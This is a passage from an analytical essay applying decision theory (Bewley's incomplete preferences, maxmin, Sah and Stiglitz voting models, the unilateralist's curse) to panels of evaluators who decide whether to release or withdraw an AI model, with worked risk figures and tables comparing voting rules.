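If the evaluators do have the same values, the obstacle disappears. A second theorem by Danan and colleagues covers options whose outcomes all members value in the same way. The group respects unanimity over such options if and only if each of its priors lies in the convex hull of the members' priors, meaning that it is a weighted average of them. For A to E, the group's priors must therefore lie in the interval from 0.02 to 0.4 per cent.

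The theorem also lets the group use a single weighted average of the five predictions instead of the whole interval. That average would respect every unanimous preference and rank every pair of options. A unanimity gate corresponds to the whole interval, which gives the least decisive ranking the theorem permits. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong proposed using the whole interval as a criterion for public policy in 2014, and *Robust Social Planning* (2025) points out that this leaves some policies unranked. Because an average also respects unanimity, justifying a veto for everyone requires a reason not to average, such as the lack of any good basis for choosing the weights.

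Kurata and Nakamura set a limit in the other direction. Suppose members have common tastes but each holds a range of priors, and the group must not find one option at least as good as another when no member does. Then, for every way of picking one prior from each member, the group's set must contain some weighted average of those picks. For example, suppose one evaluator puts the risk between 0.08 and 0.2 per cent, another puts it between 0.3 and 0.4, and neither finds release at least as good as holding. The theorem by Danan and colleagues would still let the group adopt 0.08 per cent as its only prior, and then release. Kurata and Nakamura's condition forbids this, because when the picks are 0.2 and 0.3, the group must keep some prior between those two.

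### When evaluators have seen different evidence

Even with common values and a common harm, a unanimous clearance may not deserve trust. Mongin gives the example of an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and tell nobody its colour. An observer asks both whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew white will expect the other to have drawn black, and so will say odd. If both say odd, the observer should infer that both drew white and that the total is therefore even, the opposite of what they agreed on.

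Something similar could happen with a release. Suppose that a catastrophe requires two capabilities, and that a different evaluator tests the model for each. The risk is 1 per cent if the model has both capabilities and zero otherwise. Each evaluator finds the capability it tested for and gives the other a 5 per cent chance of being present, so each predicts a risk of 0.05 per cent and clears the release. But an evaluator who had found nothing would have predicted zero. Anyone who knows how the tests work can therefore infer from the two predictions that the model has both capabilities, and that the risk is 1 per cent, ten times the threshold.

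This problem cannot arise for Bewley's decision maker, because all the priors belong to one person with one body of evidence. For a panel, Mongin proposes communication. Once the two people with the urn hear each other's answers, both change their minds, and the observer can then safely adopt their new agreement. Mongin conjectures that more complicated cases would need many rounds of exchange. In the release example, one round is enough. Each evaluator sees the other's prediction of 0.05 per cent, revises its own to 1 per cent, and blocks the release. If the developer instead applied the gate before the evaluators saw each other's predictions, the model would be released.

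## How often would unanimity block a release, compared with other rules?

If each of five fairly accurate evaluators has a veto, they will often block a model that is safe enough to release. Allowing one dissent prevents much of this blocking but increases the number of dangerous models released.

Bewley's model gives only the direction of the effect. When a developer adds an evaluator to a unanimity gate, release has to be better under one more prior, so the addition can block a release but can't overturn an existing veto. Hill proves a more general result for two people with the same utilities. The first makes every comparison the second makes if and only if, for each choice, the first uses only priors that the second also uses. In the running example, a sixth evaluator who predicted a risk of 0.01 per cent would not help the developer, because E would still block the release.

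Bewley's model doesn't include a true risk that evaluators estimate with error, so one must be added to work out how often a gate blocks the wrong AI models. For a one-off event, the true risk could be the risk that an evaluator would predict with all the evidence that testing could provide. Here, an AI model is *acceptable* if its true risk is below the break-even risk of 0.1 per cent, and *dangerous* if it is above.

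Suppose each evaluator has a 90 per cent chance of clearing an acceptable model, independently of the others. A panel of n evaluators clears it unanimously with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 59 per cent for a panel of five, 35 per cent for ten and 12 per cent for twenty. The probability falls because a larger panel has more evaluators who might make a mistake, even though each is just as accurate.

### A fuller case with five evaluators

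A rule that blocked every model would never release a dangerous one, so a comparison of rules must count both the acceptable models blocked and the dangerous models released. Evaluators of rare events are likely to be wrong by some factor, so a logarithmic scale suits their errors. On that scale, the standard deviation of the predictions of A to E is a factor of about three. If errors are independent and normally distributed with this standard deviation, an evaluator clears an acceptable model with a true risk of 0.033 per cent 84 per cent of the time, and a dangerous model with a true risk of 0.3 per cent 16 per cent of the time. Each model's true risk is one standard deviation from the threshold.

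| Clearances needed | Chance of releasing the acceptable model | Chance of releasing the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 42% | 0.01% |
| Four of five | 82% | 0.28% |
| Three of five | 97% | 3.1% |
| Any one of five | 99.99% | 58% |

Unanimity blocks the acceptable model more than half the time. Allowing one dissent nearly doubles that model's chance of release, but also raises the dangerous model's chance from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 360.

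Most mistaken blocking happens near the threshold. If the acceptable model's true risk were 0.011 per cent, two standard deviations below the threshold, unanimity would release the model 89 per cent of the time.

### Hierarchies, polyarchies and the best number of clearances

Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, consider organisations whose members have the same goals but make mistakes in judging projects. If each of n members approves a project with probability p, and the organisation needs at least k approvals, it accepts the project with probability

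h(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. The table comes from this formula, with p = 0.84 for the acceptable model and 0.16 for the dangerous one.

In a *hierarchy*, each level passes up only the projects it approves, so acceptance requires every level's approval. In a *polyarchy*, any unit can accept a project by itself. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), which presents an earlier version of the theory, also covers an organisation that accepts every project unless some unit vetoes it. Such an organisation accepts the same projects as a hierarchy, so in this model a single-veto rule and a unanimity rule have the same error rates.

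A hierarchy can need fewer evaluations than a committee in which everyone evaluates everything. If the five evaluators worked in sequence and stopped at the first objection, they would need on average 3.6 evaluations for the acceptable model and 1.2 for the dangerous one. However, working in sequence takes longer.

To find the best k, compare unanimity with four-of-five. They lead to different decisions only when exactly four evaluators clear the model. This happens 39.7 per cent of the time with the acceptable model and 0.27 per cent of the time with the dangerous one, a ratio of about 149. Unanimity is therefore better only if

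(odds that a candidate model is dangerous) × (loss from releasing a dangerous model ÷ gain from releasing an acceptable one) > 149.

We call the left side the *cost-weighted odds*. The four-of-five rule is best when these odds are between about 5 and 149, and the three-of-five rule is best when they are between about 0.2 and 5.

In the running example, releasing the acceptable model has a utility of 0.67 and releasing the dangerous one has a utility of −2. The loss is three times the gain, so unanimity is the best rule only if dangerous candidates outnumber acceptable ones by about 50 to 1. If half of all candidates are dangerous, the average utility per candidate is 0.29 under three-of-five, 0.27 under four-of-five, 0.14 under unanimity and 0.12 with a single evaluator.

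This result holds even though a catastrophe is worth −999, because the dangerous model has only a 0.3 per cent risk of causing one. If errors are usually around a factor of three, a much more dangerous model would alarm almost every evaluator. The result changes if evaluators can miss a hazard completely. Suppose the dangerous model has a true risk of 10 per cent and each evaluator still has a 16 per cent chance of clearing it. Releasing it is then worth −99, and unanimity is best once slightly more than half of all candidates are dangerous. If only one in ten is dangerous, four-of-five is best. The case for unanimity therefore depends more on how badly an evaluator can underestimate the probability of a catastrophe than on how bad the catastrophe would be.

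As a panel grows, the best number of clearances to require also grows, but by less than the number of evaluators added. Sah and Stiglitz show that if the two kinds of individual error are equally likely, this number rises by about one for every two new evaluators. A developer that keeps requiring unanimity therefore moves further from the best rule as its panel grows. With ten evaluators as accurate as these five, unanimity would be best only if the cost-weighted odds exceeded about 625,000.

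The wording of a four-of-five rule also matters when its panel grows. Adding a sixth evaluator makes release more likely if the rule requires four clearances, since one more person might supply the fourth, but less likely if the rule allows at most one objection.

### The unilateralist's curse works in both directions

The last row of the table is an instance of the *unilateralist's curse*, a term from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The curse arises when several agents all care about the common good and any of them can carry out an initiative alone. In one of the paper's examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it would do more good than harm and goes ahead. Even if no country is biased, the outcome depends on the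 highest of the twenty estimates, which is usually too high. With five agents and normally distributed errors, an initiative whose true value is one standard deviation below zero goes ahead 58 per cent of the time.

The same reasoning also counts against vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues apply it to agents who can each *spoil* an initiative, such as the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and describe the two cases as formally equivalent with the sign reversed. When each evaluator has a veto, the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate, which is usually too pessimistic. In the table, unanimity blocks the acceptable model 58 per cent of the time, even though that model is one standard deviation on the safe side of the threshold.

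One remedy is for evaluators to share their evidence first. Another is for each evaluator to judge how dangerous the model is likely to be *given* that everyone else has cleared it, because a veto changes the decision only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which the true values and the errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Four agents who can each act alone do best if each acts only when their own estimate of the action's value exceeds 1. By symmetry, four people who each have a veto should use it only when their estimate is below −1.

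Sah and Stiglitz similarly conclude that each screener in a hierarchy should apply a laxer standard than in a polyarchy, because other people will check the same project. Evaluators who reasoned this way would block fewer acceptable models than the table suggests, but also fewer dangerous ones.

The third remedy is a majority vote, which depends on the median estimate, so outliers have little effect. Bostrom and colleagues find that with five agents, a majority vote gives results close to the best possible.

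Bostrom and colleagues accept, however, that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good in the past, if other forces made people too reluctant to act alone. Similarly, if commercial pressure makes a company too eager to release, a veto's bias towards blocking could bring its decisions closer to the right ones. But the bias could just as well be too strong or too weak, and it would disappear if evaluators adjusted their standards as the theory recommends.

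### Shared errors

So far the evaluators' errors have been independent. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, extend the model of Sah and Stiglitz to this case. Evaluator i's error is

√ρ W + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ,

where W is common to the whole panel, εᵢ is the evaluator's own, and both are standard normal. The correlation ρ is 0 if errors are independent. As it approaches 1, every voting rule comes to behave like a single evaluator, because everybody votes the same way.

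If each of the five evaluators is as accurate as before but the correlation is 0.5, the results are:

| Clearances needed | Chance of releasing the acceptable model | Chance of releasing the dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 59% | 1.5% |
| Four of five | 79% | 4.7% |
| Three of five | 89% | 11% |
| Any one of five | 98.5% | 41% |

With a correlation of 0.5, unanimity blocks 41 per cent of acceptable models instead of 58 per cent, but it releases about 150 times as many dangerous ones. That correlation is not extreme, since Li and Hai found an average of about 0.6 between open-weight language models from different families.

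Correlated errors reduce blocking even more in larger panels. Twenty evaluators of this accuracy would unanimously clear the acceptable model 3 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, and 35 per cent of the time if the correlation were 0.5.

When evaluators share errors, unanimity protects less but is the best rule in more cases. Exactly four of the five evaluators now clear the acceptable model 20 per cent of the time and the dangerous one 3.2 per cent of the time, a ratio of about 6. Unanimity therefore beats four-of-five once the cost-weighted odds exceed 6, rather than 149. In the running example, dangerous candidates need only outnumber acceptable ones by about 2 to 1. The threshold falls because the four clearances partly repeat one another, which makes them weaker evidence against the single objection.

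If the cost-weighted odds are high enough, no panel result justifies release. When evaluators' errors are independent, a unanimous clearance is about 4,200 times as likely for the acceptable model as for the dangerous one. At a correlation of 0.5, it is only 39 times as likely, so the developer should hold the model back if the cost-weighted odds exceed 39, even if all five evaluators clear it.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a convenient formula for what correlation costs a panel. In terms of how much the share of votes varies, n voters with correlation γ are equivalent to

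n/(1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. The same formula applies to the precision of an average of numerical estimates, so five evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of further evaluators with the same correlation could bring the total above two.

Errors may also be more strongly correlated for dangerous models than for acceptable ones. Li and Hai point out that unanimous approval can then be a bad sign. Suppose a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of fooling all five evaluators together, and that otherwise each clears it independently with probability 6.5 per cent. Their individual accuracy is about the same as before. Five clearances are now only about four times as likely for the acceptable model as for the dangerous one, while four clearances and an objection are more than 5,000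 times as likely. The objection is reassuring because it suggests that nothing has fooled the whole panel, yet a unanimity gate would release the model after five clearances and hold it after four clearances and an objection. These probabilities are invented, but the problem is general. *JuryProbe* (2026), which concerns panels of AI judges that check factual claims, notes that a panel looks most reliable when all its judges make the same mistake, so a procedure that looks for disagreement cannot detect that mistake.

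### Averages and medians

Votes discard information, since E's vote would be the same at 0.11 per cent as at 50. A developer that has numerical predictions can combine them in other ways. For the five evaluators, the main rules give these results:

| Rule | Number compared with 0.1% | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.4% (the highest) | hold |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.118% | hold |
| Four-of-five | 0.08% (the second highest) | release |
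| Geometric mean | 0.066% | release |
| Median, or three-of-five | 0.05% | release |
| Any one suffices | 0.02% (the lowest) | release |

The *arithmetic mean* is appropriate if each evaluator has a one in five chance of being right. Release is then worth −0.18, the average of the five expected utilities. This rule allows for the possibility that E has noticed something the others missed. But it also lets anyone veto the release by naming a large enough number. On a panel of five, a prediction of 0.5 per cent blocks the release even if everyone else predicts zero.

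A gate could instead assume that disagreement is noise and use the *geometric mean*, the fifth root of the product of the five predictions. If errors are symmetric on a logarithmic scale, this is the natural estimate of the true risk. The arithmetic mean would be too high, by about 80 per cent for a large panel whose errors have a standard deviation of a factor of three. In the fuller case with independent errors, this gate would do better than three-of-five on both counts, releasing the acceptable model 98.7 per cent of the time and the dangerous one 1.3 per cent.

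But the geometric mean gives too much power to people who predict almost no risk. If A predicted 0.0001 per cent instead of 0.02, the geometric mean would be only 0.06 per cent even if E predicted a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, and few people would want to release a model on that basis.

No single evaluator can move the *median* far, even with an extreme prediction. This protects against exaggeration in either direction, but it also means that E cannot stop the release even with excellent evidence. *Four-of-five* is a compromise under which any two evaluators can block a release but one alone cannot, whatever their reason. That is sensible if the lone dissenter is careless or obstructive, but dangerous if they are the only one who understands the relevant hazard.

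The choice between the two means depends partly on how much the evaluators' errors are shared. The developer should base the decision on the expected risk, which is higher than the geometric mean because the true risk might be well above it. Suppose the developer started with no view about the risk's order of magnitude. If the evaluators' errors are independent, the spread of their five predictions implies an expected risk of about 0.075 per cent, which favours release. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same spread implies about 0.14 per cent, which favours holding. The spread reflects only the errors that the evaluators do not share, so they could share a large error even when their predictions are close together.

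### Letting the stakes decide how many priors count

Hill wants wider agreement when more is at stake, and so uses a *confidence ranking*, a series of sets of priors in which each set contains the one before. The stakes of a choice determine which set the decision maker uses, and Bewley's test applies only to that set. Hill suggests that for a country, the smallest set might represent the cabinet, the next the whole government, and the next all elected representatives.

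Suppose the developer regards B, C and D as its core panel and also consults A and E when the worst outcome is below −100. The worst outcome of full release is −999, so all five have to agree, and E blocks it. A release in one small market, at a hundredth of the scale, has payoffs of 0.01 and −9.99. E still thinks this is worse than holding, so it fails under Bewley's rule. Under Hill's rule, only the core panel counts because the worst outcome is above −100, and all three members favour release. If errors are independent, as in the fuller case, three evaluators would unanimously clear the acceptable model 60 per cent of the time and the dangerous one 0.4 per cent.

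This seems a reasonable way to make blocking most likely when a mistake would be worst. Hill leaves open how to measure stakes. They could depend on the best outcome instead of the worst, and then a very beneficial model would face the larger panel even if it could do little harm. The developer also has to decide who belongs to the core, and in this example that choice determines whether the small release goes ahead.

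The developer could also exploit the rule by entering a hundred small markets one at a time, each with the core panel's approval, and end up with the full release that E would have blocked. Hill discusses a similar case, in which someone is always willing to add one more 10-dollar bet to their portfolio but is undecided about a thousand such bets at once. He weakens the transitivity axiom so that the person may remain undecided about the thousand. A release gate needs a rule against such splitting. For example, it could measure the stakes of each step by the total exposure so far.

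Sometimes a decision maker has to choose even though the priors disagree. Hill describes two ways to do this. One is to keep to the set of priors that the stakes call for, and the other is to "go on hunches" and use the smallest set, the core. A developer using the maxmin rule would hold the model back under the first approach, because release is worth −3 by E's prior. Under the second, the developer would release it, because release is worth at least 0.2 by every prior in the core.

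### When one supporting prior is enough

*Justifiable preferences* (Lehrer and Teper, 2011) describes the opposite extreme from a unanimity gate. One favourable prior is enough to justify a choice, so the rule amounts to a polyarchy.

*Rational Preference and Rationalizable Choice* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Giarlotta and colleagues, 2016) shows that the two extreme rules can use the same set of priors, with Bewley's rule representing a person's firm judgements and Lehrer and Teper's representing the choices that person could justify.

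An argument for the permissive rule is that it blocks a model only when no evaluator on the panel supports releasing it. In the fuller case, however, it releases the dangerous model 58 per cent of the time if the evaluators' errors are independent, and 41 per cent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If half of all candidates are dangerous and errors are independent, the average utility per candidate is −0.25, so the developer would do better to release nothing.

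The rule also allows inconsistent sequences of decisions. Suppose the developer has improved its model so that an uneventful release is worth 1.1 rather than 1, while a catastrophe is still worth −999. The developer could withdraw the improved version by citing E, and later release the original by citing A. Each step is justifiable, but all five evaluators consider the original worse than the improved version it replaced.

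Lehrer and Teper define a more general class of preferences that covers rules between the extremes. In this class, x is preferred to y if x is better under every prior in at least one of several sets of priors. A four-of-five rule has this form. The sets are the five possible groups of four evaluators, and the developer releases if all four members of any group favour release. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* notes that preferences in this class may be neither complete nor transitive, so a four-of-five rule that works well for choosing between releasing and holding may not rank many partial releases consistently.

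### When frequent blocking is worth the price

A developer that wants the protection of unanimity may be able to get it with much less blocking. In the fuller case with independent errors, it could release a model only if the geometric mean of the evaluators' predictions is below 0.048 per cent. It would then release the dangerous model 0.01 per cent of the time, the same as under unanimity, but the acceptable one 77 per cent of the time instead of 42. This rule would still block the model in the running example, where the geometric mean is 0.066 per cent. It departs from Bewley's theory, since it would also block a model for which all five evaluators predicted 0.06 per cent.

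But if evaluators can give only a yes or no, or have reasons to distort their predictions, the developer may have to rely on votes instead of an average. Unanimity is then justified if the cost-weighted odds are high enough, and the required level is much lower when evaluators tend to make the same errors. Unanimity could also be right when each evaluator understands a hazard that the others do not, because the others could otherwise outvote the only one competent to judge it.

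Li and Hai tested this way of choosing the number of votes on 174,384 votes from 28 language models, covering tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They used half of the test items to choose a voting threshold for the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by how serious each of the two errors is, while treating the models' errors as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.77. Most of the gain therefore came from weighing the seriousness of the two errors, even though the correlations were substantial.

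The harm from a mistaken block depends on whether someone can reverse it. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had panels of one to six language models check AI-written database queries, and accepted a query only if every model called it correct. Small unanimous panels of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries while still passing many good ones, although the results varied considerably with the choice of models. Unanimity suited this task partly because a rejected query went to a human reviewer, who could still accept it. A release gate has the same advantage only if a veto leads to a prompt second review. Otherwise, the developer in the fuller case loses 0.67, two-thirds of the value of an uneventful release, each time the panel blocks the acceptable model.

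## What counts as the status quo, and what if holding back is also risky?

Bewley's rule favours whatever a developer is already doing or already plans to do, so it favours holding a model back only while that is the status quo. A scheduled launch may be the status quo, and after a launch the rule tends to favour keeping the model in use. Holding a model back can also cause harm, and in that case Bewley's rule and the maxmin rule may recommend opposite decisions.

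Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, describe the status quo as either doing nothing or keeping to one's current or previous decision. If nobody has yet decided to release a model, both descriptions mean holding it back. Once the developer has set a launch date, keeping to the current decision means releasing the model, even though doing nothing would still mean holding it back.

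### Bewley's three versions of inertia

Bewley starts from the problem that someone who chose a complete plan at the beginning of life, with a response to every contingency, would have no use for a status quo later on. He gives three ways of finding one.

In the first version, a new option arrives by surprise, because the person had given it zero probability of appearing. If the old plan is still feasible, the person keeps to it unless another plan is better under every prior. The person therefore compares new options with "planned behavior", so someone who planned to act needs a reason to stop. Bewley does not think it irrational to be surprised, unless the person had good reason to doubt the assumption that proved false.

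In the second version, the person foresees the new options and can decline each one for a payoff of zero. They use a new option only if, under every prior, using it is better than declining it. For a new AI model, this makes holding the model back the status quo, whatever the developer has announced.

Bewley proves that a plan of this second kind can also be one that no other plan beats, but only if the payoffs from different options add up and are independent of each other. Suppose a developer could release the model in the running example, which pays −999 in the catastrophe state and 1 otherwise, and could later release a defensive tool that pays 1,000 in the catastrophe state and −0.5 otherwise. The tool alone is worth about −0.3 under evaluator A's prior and 3.5 under E's, so it ranks neither above nor below doing nothing. The same is true of the model alone. Together they pay 1 in the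 catastrophe state and 0.5 otherwise, which is better than doing nothing in both states. A developer that insists on justifying each release separately will release neither. Real releases are unlikely to be independent, since each one affects the developer's income, its later models and its rivals.

The third version drops the idea of a complete plan. Bewley says people lack the imagination to make one, so more computing power would not make it possible. They make approximate plans instead, and abandon them only for an improvement. If they have not planned how to react to a new option, they use it only if it looks better under every prior when they learn of it. Bewley thinks this loose version is probably the one to use in applications.

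He also shows that it can leave people worse off. A person borrows against a future income of either 3 or 5, and puts the probability of the low income between one-sixth and one-third. They borrow 2, ignoring a small chance that someone will later offer them insurance. When the offer comes, buying is better under some of their priors and worse under others, so they decline. Yet if they had borrowed slightly more and planned to buy a little insurance if it was offered, they would have been better off under every prior, however small the chance of an offer. A developer that plans a launch without allowing for a late warning could make the same mistake.

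### When the launch is already planned

Suppose all five evaluators clear the model, and the developer schedules a launch for Tuesday. On the Friday before, evaluator E discovers a problem and raises its prediction from 0.08 to 0.4 per cent, while the other four stay below the threshold of 0.1 per cent. If the scheduled launch counts as the status quo, the developer cancels only if cancelling is better under every evaluator's prior. Cancelling is better only under E's, so the launch goes ahead, whereas a unanimity gate applied on Friday would stop it.

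There are reasons to treat the planned launch as the status quo. Bewley's first version does so explicitly. The plan also passed a demanding test when the developer adopted it, and other people have since made arrangements that depend on it. A plan is also much less useful if any late doubt can overturn it.

But the first version applies only to surprises, and a developer that pays people to look for dangers can hardly have assigned zero probability to finding one. Its plan is presumably to launch *if* the final results are good enough, so holding on Friday is part of the plan. This reply seems decisive if a release gate was already in force when the developer set the launch date. It is weaker if the warning concerns a kind of harm that nobody thought to test for.

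Treating the launch as the status quo would also let the developer choose its own burden of proof. If it announced a date before testing began, a single evaluator could block a cancellation instead of blocking the launch. Bewley's decision maker is a single person with no motive to do this, but a developer that answers to outside evaluators may have one. The convenience of keeping to a plan is also a weak reason to accept a possible loss of 999.

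News reports about GPT-6.1 Astra leave it unclear whether the status quo was holding the model or releasing it, since one described OpenAI as holding off on a release and another as halting a roll-out. Release rules can avoid this ambiguity by making holding the default until the final clearance.

### A model that is already in use

Suppose the developer released the model some time ago, and today the five evaluators make the same predictions as in the running example. If withdrawing the model causes no losses itself, withdrawal is worth 0. Only E thinks withdrawal is better than leaving the model in use, so under Bewley's rule the model stays in use, even though the same five predictions would have blocked its release.

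The evidence can get much worse before this changes. Suppose all five predictions rise and fall in proportion, so that E's is always twenty times A's. The developer releases the model only if E's prediction is below 0.1 per cent, which puts A's below 0.005 per cent. It withdraws the model only if A's prediction is above 0.1 per cent, by which point E's is above 2 per cent and E values continued use at less than −19. Between those points, the decision depends on whether the model is already out. The two points differ by a factor equal to the ratio of the highest prediction to the lowest, so the more the evaluators disagree, the harder it is to withdraw a model.

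A rule that lets any one evaluator force a withdrawal has the opposite result, because E's objection takes the model down. A single veto and Bewley's rule can lead to the same decisions before launch, but they lead to different ones afterward. Forced withdrawal fits Bewley's theory only if the status quo is defined as a world without the model, even while people are using it.

Some reluctance to withdraw makes sense even without inertia. If users have come to depend on the model and withdrawal causes a loss of 1, a developer with a single prior should withdraw only when the risk is above 0.2 per cent, rather than 0.1 per cent. E would still want to withdraw. People can estimate and debate such a loss, whereas inertia favours the model in use regardless of how much would be lost by changing it.

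Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, finds a similar asymmetry in a model of people who favour their status quo. When the value of the status quo is certain, they are always more averse to unclear odds than they would be without a status quo. When its value is uncertain, they may choose an option with unclear odds over a sure payoff they would otherwise have preferred.

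### The maxmin rule

The maxmin rule, which scores each option by its lowest expected utility, does not depend on the status quo. But it gives the same result as Bewley's rule whenever holding back is the status quo and the value of holding back is certain.

To prove this, let holding be worth h under every prior. A developer following Bewley's rule releases if and only if

E_p[release] > h for every prior p in P.

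The set P is closed, so release has a lowest expected utility at some prior in it, and the condition is the same as

min E_p[release] > h.

Holding is worth h under every prior, so its lowest expected utility is also h. The second condition therefore means that release has the higher maxmin score. If the two sides are equal, maxmin ranks the options equally, and the rules still agree as long as the developer breaks the tie by holding.

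Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, prove the earlier result that maxmin is the only complete ranking that satisfies both consistency and default to certainty. Suppose a complete ranking satisfies both. For any option, let m be its lowest expected utility and R the sure payoff that the ranking treats as equally good.

- If R were above m, some prior would value the option at less than R. Default to certainty would then put R strictly above the option.
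- If R were below m, the option would still be at least as good as a sure payoff of m under every prior. The complete ranking would have to agree, and so would put the option strictly above R.

Either result contradicts the choice of R, so R equals m, and the complete ranking is maxmin.

Gilboa and colleagues interpret the two rankings as two kinds of rationality. A choice is *objectively rational* if the person can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong. Bewley's rule represents objective rationality, and maxmin represents subjective rationality. Gilboa and colleagues accept that default to certainty is a strong requirement, and that many people think it unreasonable to judge an option by its worst case. Without default to certainty, the developer could apply maxmin to a smaller set of priors, such as the core panel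 in the discussion of Hill's rule, and release the model.

Maxmin ignores the status quo, so it leads to the same choice after launch as before. Continued use scores −3 and withdrawal scores 0, so the developer withdraws. A panel whose members can each block a launch and later force a withdrawal therefore follows maxmin, provided the value of not having the model is certain.

The two rules also differ over safeguards. Bewley observes that people who follow maxmin are very willing to buy insurance, while uncertainty can deter people who follow his theory from buying it. Suppose the model is in use, and a new safeguard would reduce the loss from a catastrophe by 500. The safeguard is worth 0.1 under A's prior and 2 under E's. Under Bewley's rule, the developer installs it only if it costs less than 0.1, because every prior has to favour the change. Under maxmin, the developer would pay up to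 2.

### When holding is risky too

So far we have assumed that holding a model back is worth 0 whatever happens. This is often unrealistic, since a rival may release a similar model anyway, and the people who defend computer networks or hospitals may need the new model to prepare.

Suppose that a rival is likely to release a comparable model within months. An early release might mainly help defenders, who could use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything like it. Or it might mainly help attackers. A panel of two evaluators, whom we can again call A and B but with new numbers, agree on these utilities:

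| | Release | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Early release mainly helps defenders | −0.5 | −10 |
| Early release mainly helps attackers | −6.5 | −2 |

A gives the first state a probability of 75 per cent and B gives it 25 per cent. Their expected utilities are:

| | Release | Hold | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | −2 | −8 | release |
| Evaluator B | −5 | −4 | hold |
| Lowest value | −5 | −8 | release (by maxmin) |

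The evaluators disagree about whether release is better than holding, so Bewley's model leaves the two options unranked, and a developer whose status quo is holding continues to hold. A developer using maxmin releases, because the worst assessment of release is −5 and the worst assessment of holding is −8.

The rules now give different results because they make different comparisons. Bewley's rule compares release with holding under the same prior, first A's and then B's. Maxmin compares the lowest value of release, which is B's, with the lowest value of holding, which is A's. If release is better under every prior, maxmin also selects release. At the prior where release is worth least, holding is worth even less, so the lowest value of holding must be below the lowest value of release. But when the value of holding varies between priors, maxmin can select release even if release is not better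 under every prior, as the example shows.

A gate that considers only the danger of releasing a model ignores the danger of holding it back. In this example, release is better than holding if the chance that it mainly helps defenders exceeds about 32 per cent. The evaluators should therefore estimate that chance, but a risk threshold for release alone would not show that they need this estimate.

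Maxmin also lets A get the model released over B's objection by exaggerating the dangers of delay. If A valued holding at −4.9 instead of −8, maxmin would favour holding. Under Bewley's rule, with holding as the status quo, nothing A could claim about delay would overcome B's objection.

### Twofold preferences

Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, propose a more cautious variant of Bewley's rule. The decision maker leaves the status quo only if

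min E_p[new option] > max E_p[status quo],

so that the new option at its worst is better than the status quo at its best. In the example, release is worth −5 at worst and holding is worth −4 at best, so the developer holds. The rule coincides with Bewley's if either option has the same value under every prior, and is stricter when both are uncertain.

Bewley's decision maker can calculate the value of both options under any given prior. In Echenique and colleagues' model, the decision maker knows only the range of values that each option might have. A developer might be in this position if one team reported a range for releasing a model, another reported a range for holding it back, and neither stated its assumptions. The new option and the status quo can also have different sets of priors. Echenique and colleagues suggest that a cautious person might want to use a larger set for a new medical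 treatment than for the established one.

This extra caution can lead to bad decisions. In the example with five evaluators, the model already in use is worth between −3 and 0.8. An improved version that is worth 0.1 more in both states ranges from −2.9 to 0.9. Since −2.9 is less than 0.8, the developer keeps the old version, even though the new one is better in both states. Echenique and colleagues prove that their rule always accepts such improvements only if it reduces to expected utility with a single prior. They consider this failure realistic and cite experiments in which bidders and voters overlook options that are better in every case. The rule may well describe people accurately, but as a release gate it would block safety patches.

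### Is inaction the cautious choice?

People who defend holding often appeal to the precautionary principle. Bastianello and colleagues note that the principle has no universally accepted definition. They take it to mean that a policy should be judged by the opinion of the most pessimistic expert, which is the maxmin rule. They report that several authors recommend this rule when experts disagree and some possible outcomes are catastrophic.

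On this definition, precaution supports inaction only when the consequences of inaction are reasonably well known. In the example with the rival, it supports release. One example from Bastianello and colleagues is the choice in early 2020 between a lockdown and herd immunity. Few people would call letting the virus spread the cautious option just because it was closer to doing nothing.

Holding is easier to reverse than releasing, because a developer that holds today can release next month, but nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. This is a good reason to value holding more highly, but evaluators can include it in their utilities, and if A's −8 already allows for it, it shouldn't be counted again. Irreversibility is also a concern when the developer holds, because it can't recall a rival's model either.

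Another reply is that the developer would be responsible for harm from its own release in a way that it is not responsible for harm from a rival's. Many people do think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But someone could hold this moral view with a single prior and no doubt about the probabilities. It would justify a penalty on releasing, perhaps a large one, without giving unanimity any special role.

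The best reason to be suspicious of the case for release is that every developer can make it. Each can say that its rivals will release soon, so delay would achieve nothing, and each may be right only because its rivals reason the same way. An evaluator who predicts what rivals will do therefore has to consider how they would respond if this developer held back. If they would wait too, much of the risk of holding back disappears.

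Bewley's rule doesn't resolve this dispute, because it keeps the developer at the status quo without requiring any judgement that the status quo is safe. In the example, if the developer had already released the model, the rule would equally keep it in use. Someone who thinks that holding the model back should win when evaluators disagree needs an argument that doing so is less dangerous than releasing it, or that developers systematically overstate the dangers of delay. The second claim is plausible, since developers stand to earn money from release.

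### Restricted access as a third option

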